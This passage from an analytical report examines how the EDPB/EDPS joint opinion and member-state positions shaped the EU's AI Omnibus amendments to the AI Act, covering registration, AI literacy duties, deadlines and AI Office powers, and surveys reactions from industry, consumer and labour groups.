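The February draft already applied strict necessity to deployers and to providers of ordinary systems, and the adopted paragraph follows it almost word for word. The Presidency listed no change to that article in its March note, so Inside Privacy seems mistaken in reporting that the Council's March position kept "necessary and proportionate" for this group. If so, the adopted text was stricter than the committees' draft but no stricter than the Council's, and the standard for ordinary systems came from the Council, not from a late bargain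 with Parliament.

The case that the opinion influenced the Council and Parliament is weakest on registration, where governments were already questioning the Commission's plan before the opinion appeared. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), a set of Commission answers dated 9 January, includes questions about whether the Commission had considered other ways to cut costs "while maintaining traceability" and whether it could make its guidelines on the exemption binding. The Commission replied that strong safeguards remained and that guidelines are by nature not binding.

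The Presidency restored registration in its first draft, probably because most governments wanted it back in a simpler form rather than because of the opinion. In the same note, the Presidency mentioned the opinion for Article 4a but not for registration. It also deleted the provider's summary of its reasons, which a drafter working from the opinion would probably have kept, since the two bodies particularly wanted the public to see it.

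Germany argued that without registration, market surveillance authorities would not know clearly which potentially high-risk systems were in use, and that filling in the form took little effort compared with the assessment itself. France and Sweden wanted to remove the duty to register. France objected mainly to having to document the assessment. The Commission had proposed to keep that requirement, so restoring its text would not have solved the problem France described.

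Italy and Ireland also tried to save the deleted information. Italy called the summary of reasons crucial for authorities deciding which exemptions to investigate first. Ireland wanted the register to show whether a system was available in a given country. The adopted law nevertheless kept the January compromise unchanged.

The Presidency again described its changes on access to companies' documents as aligned with the opinion. But the promise to respect authorities' "competences, tasks, powers and independence" was already in recital 157 of the 2024 Act, as the Commission had told governments on 9 January. The opinion may have helped to move these words from a recital into Article 77, where they carry more weight.

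The Council at first kept the Commission's plan to shift the general AI literacy duty from companies to governments, against the advice of the EDPB and EDPS. In February, Estonia proposed that companies keep their duty while the Commission and member states support them, especially small firms. Slovenia also wanted binding duties for companies. Parliament's committees then included a duty on companies in their report, and the final law combines it with support from governments. The EDPB and EDPS had suggested a similar combination, but so had Estonia, without citing them.

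The opinion appeared shortly before a discussion in Parliament, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. Members therefore had the chance to use it, but the timing does not show that it changed anyone's mind.

Fixed dates had so many supporters that the opinion can't have added much. Ireland considered them essential for legal certainty, and Denmark and industry also supported them. Governments also had their own reason to limit the AI Office's new powers, because those powers came at the expense of their national authorities. In the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), the Presidency explained that it was giving national authorities more involvement when the Office's decisions affect their markets, but it did not mention the joint opinion.

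Some recommendations failed for lack of support. None of the governments' February comments on Article 4a took up the "sufficiently serious" threshold. Another recommendation had Austria's support, but that was not enough. Like the EDPB and EDPS, Austria wanted enforcement of the article to broadly follow the GDPR's framework, but its reason was different. It argued that product safety enforcement could bring customs checks and on-site inspections to almost any company that makes or uses AI. The legislators did not add Austria's clause.

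### How others judged the amendments

Industry bodies welcomed the proposal but wanted it to go further. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, argues in its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the AI Act can succeed only with more realistic deadlines. The best evidence for this is that technical standards were still delayed when the negotiations ended.

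The May deal did not satisfy everyone who wanted lighter rules. Euronews' *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives, all eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports criticism that the sandboxes are too limited and that the framework relies too much on soft measures. It also reports that the Central European AI Chamber and 15 other associations had turned to the separate data package, where they thought governments were weakening the Commission's plans.

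Companies also have some reason to complain, because they will probably save less than the Commission originally estimated. More than half of the estimated savings depended on ending the literacy duty, and companies still have a version of it. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* repeats the original estimate in its coverage of the deal.

Consumer and labour groups objected to the direction of the changes. In its letter *Digital Omnibus proposals keep protections under GDPR and uphold the AI Act* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC urged governments to oppose further deregulation. On competitiveness, the Commission's own goal, BEUC argues that the companies with most to gain are not European, and that removing common rules would weaken Europe's digital sovereignty. This argument is persuasive for rules that mainly restrain the largest technology companies, but less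 so for the relief for small firms and small mid-caps, many of which are European.

AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argues that the Commission used an accelerated process meant for technical amendments to make far-reaching changes. The absence of an impact assessment supports this complaint, and the negotiations made the problem worse. For example, the Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. According to recital 7, the term does not cover AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation. This change may be sensible, but it was in neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's February draft, so the EDPB and EDPS could not comment on it in January.

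The same change counts against the view that the amendments are cosmetic. Raposo thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she sees the new law as a missed opportunity to fix this. Her best point is that a delay does not make a requirement easier to meet. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will face almost the same duties in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) therefore advises companies to keep planning for the new deadlines.

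For makers of some physical products, the law does more than delay the high-risk rules. If a lift manufacturer uses AI only to shorten waiting times, the AI should now fall outside the definition of a safety component, and the high-risk rules may never apply to it. Under recital 5, the Commission can also limit AI Act requirements where a product safety law already gives equivalent protection. "Cosmetic" therefore fairly describes what changed for most Annex III systems once the delay is over, but not the changes for products, the AI Office's new powers or the wider permission to use sensitive data.
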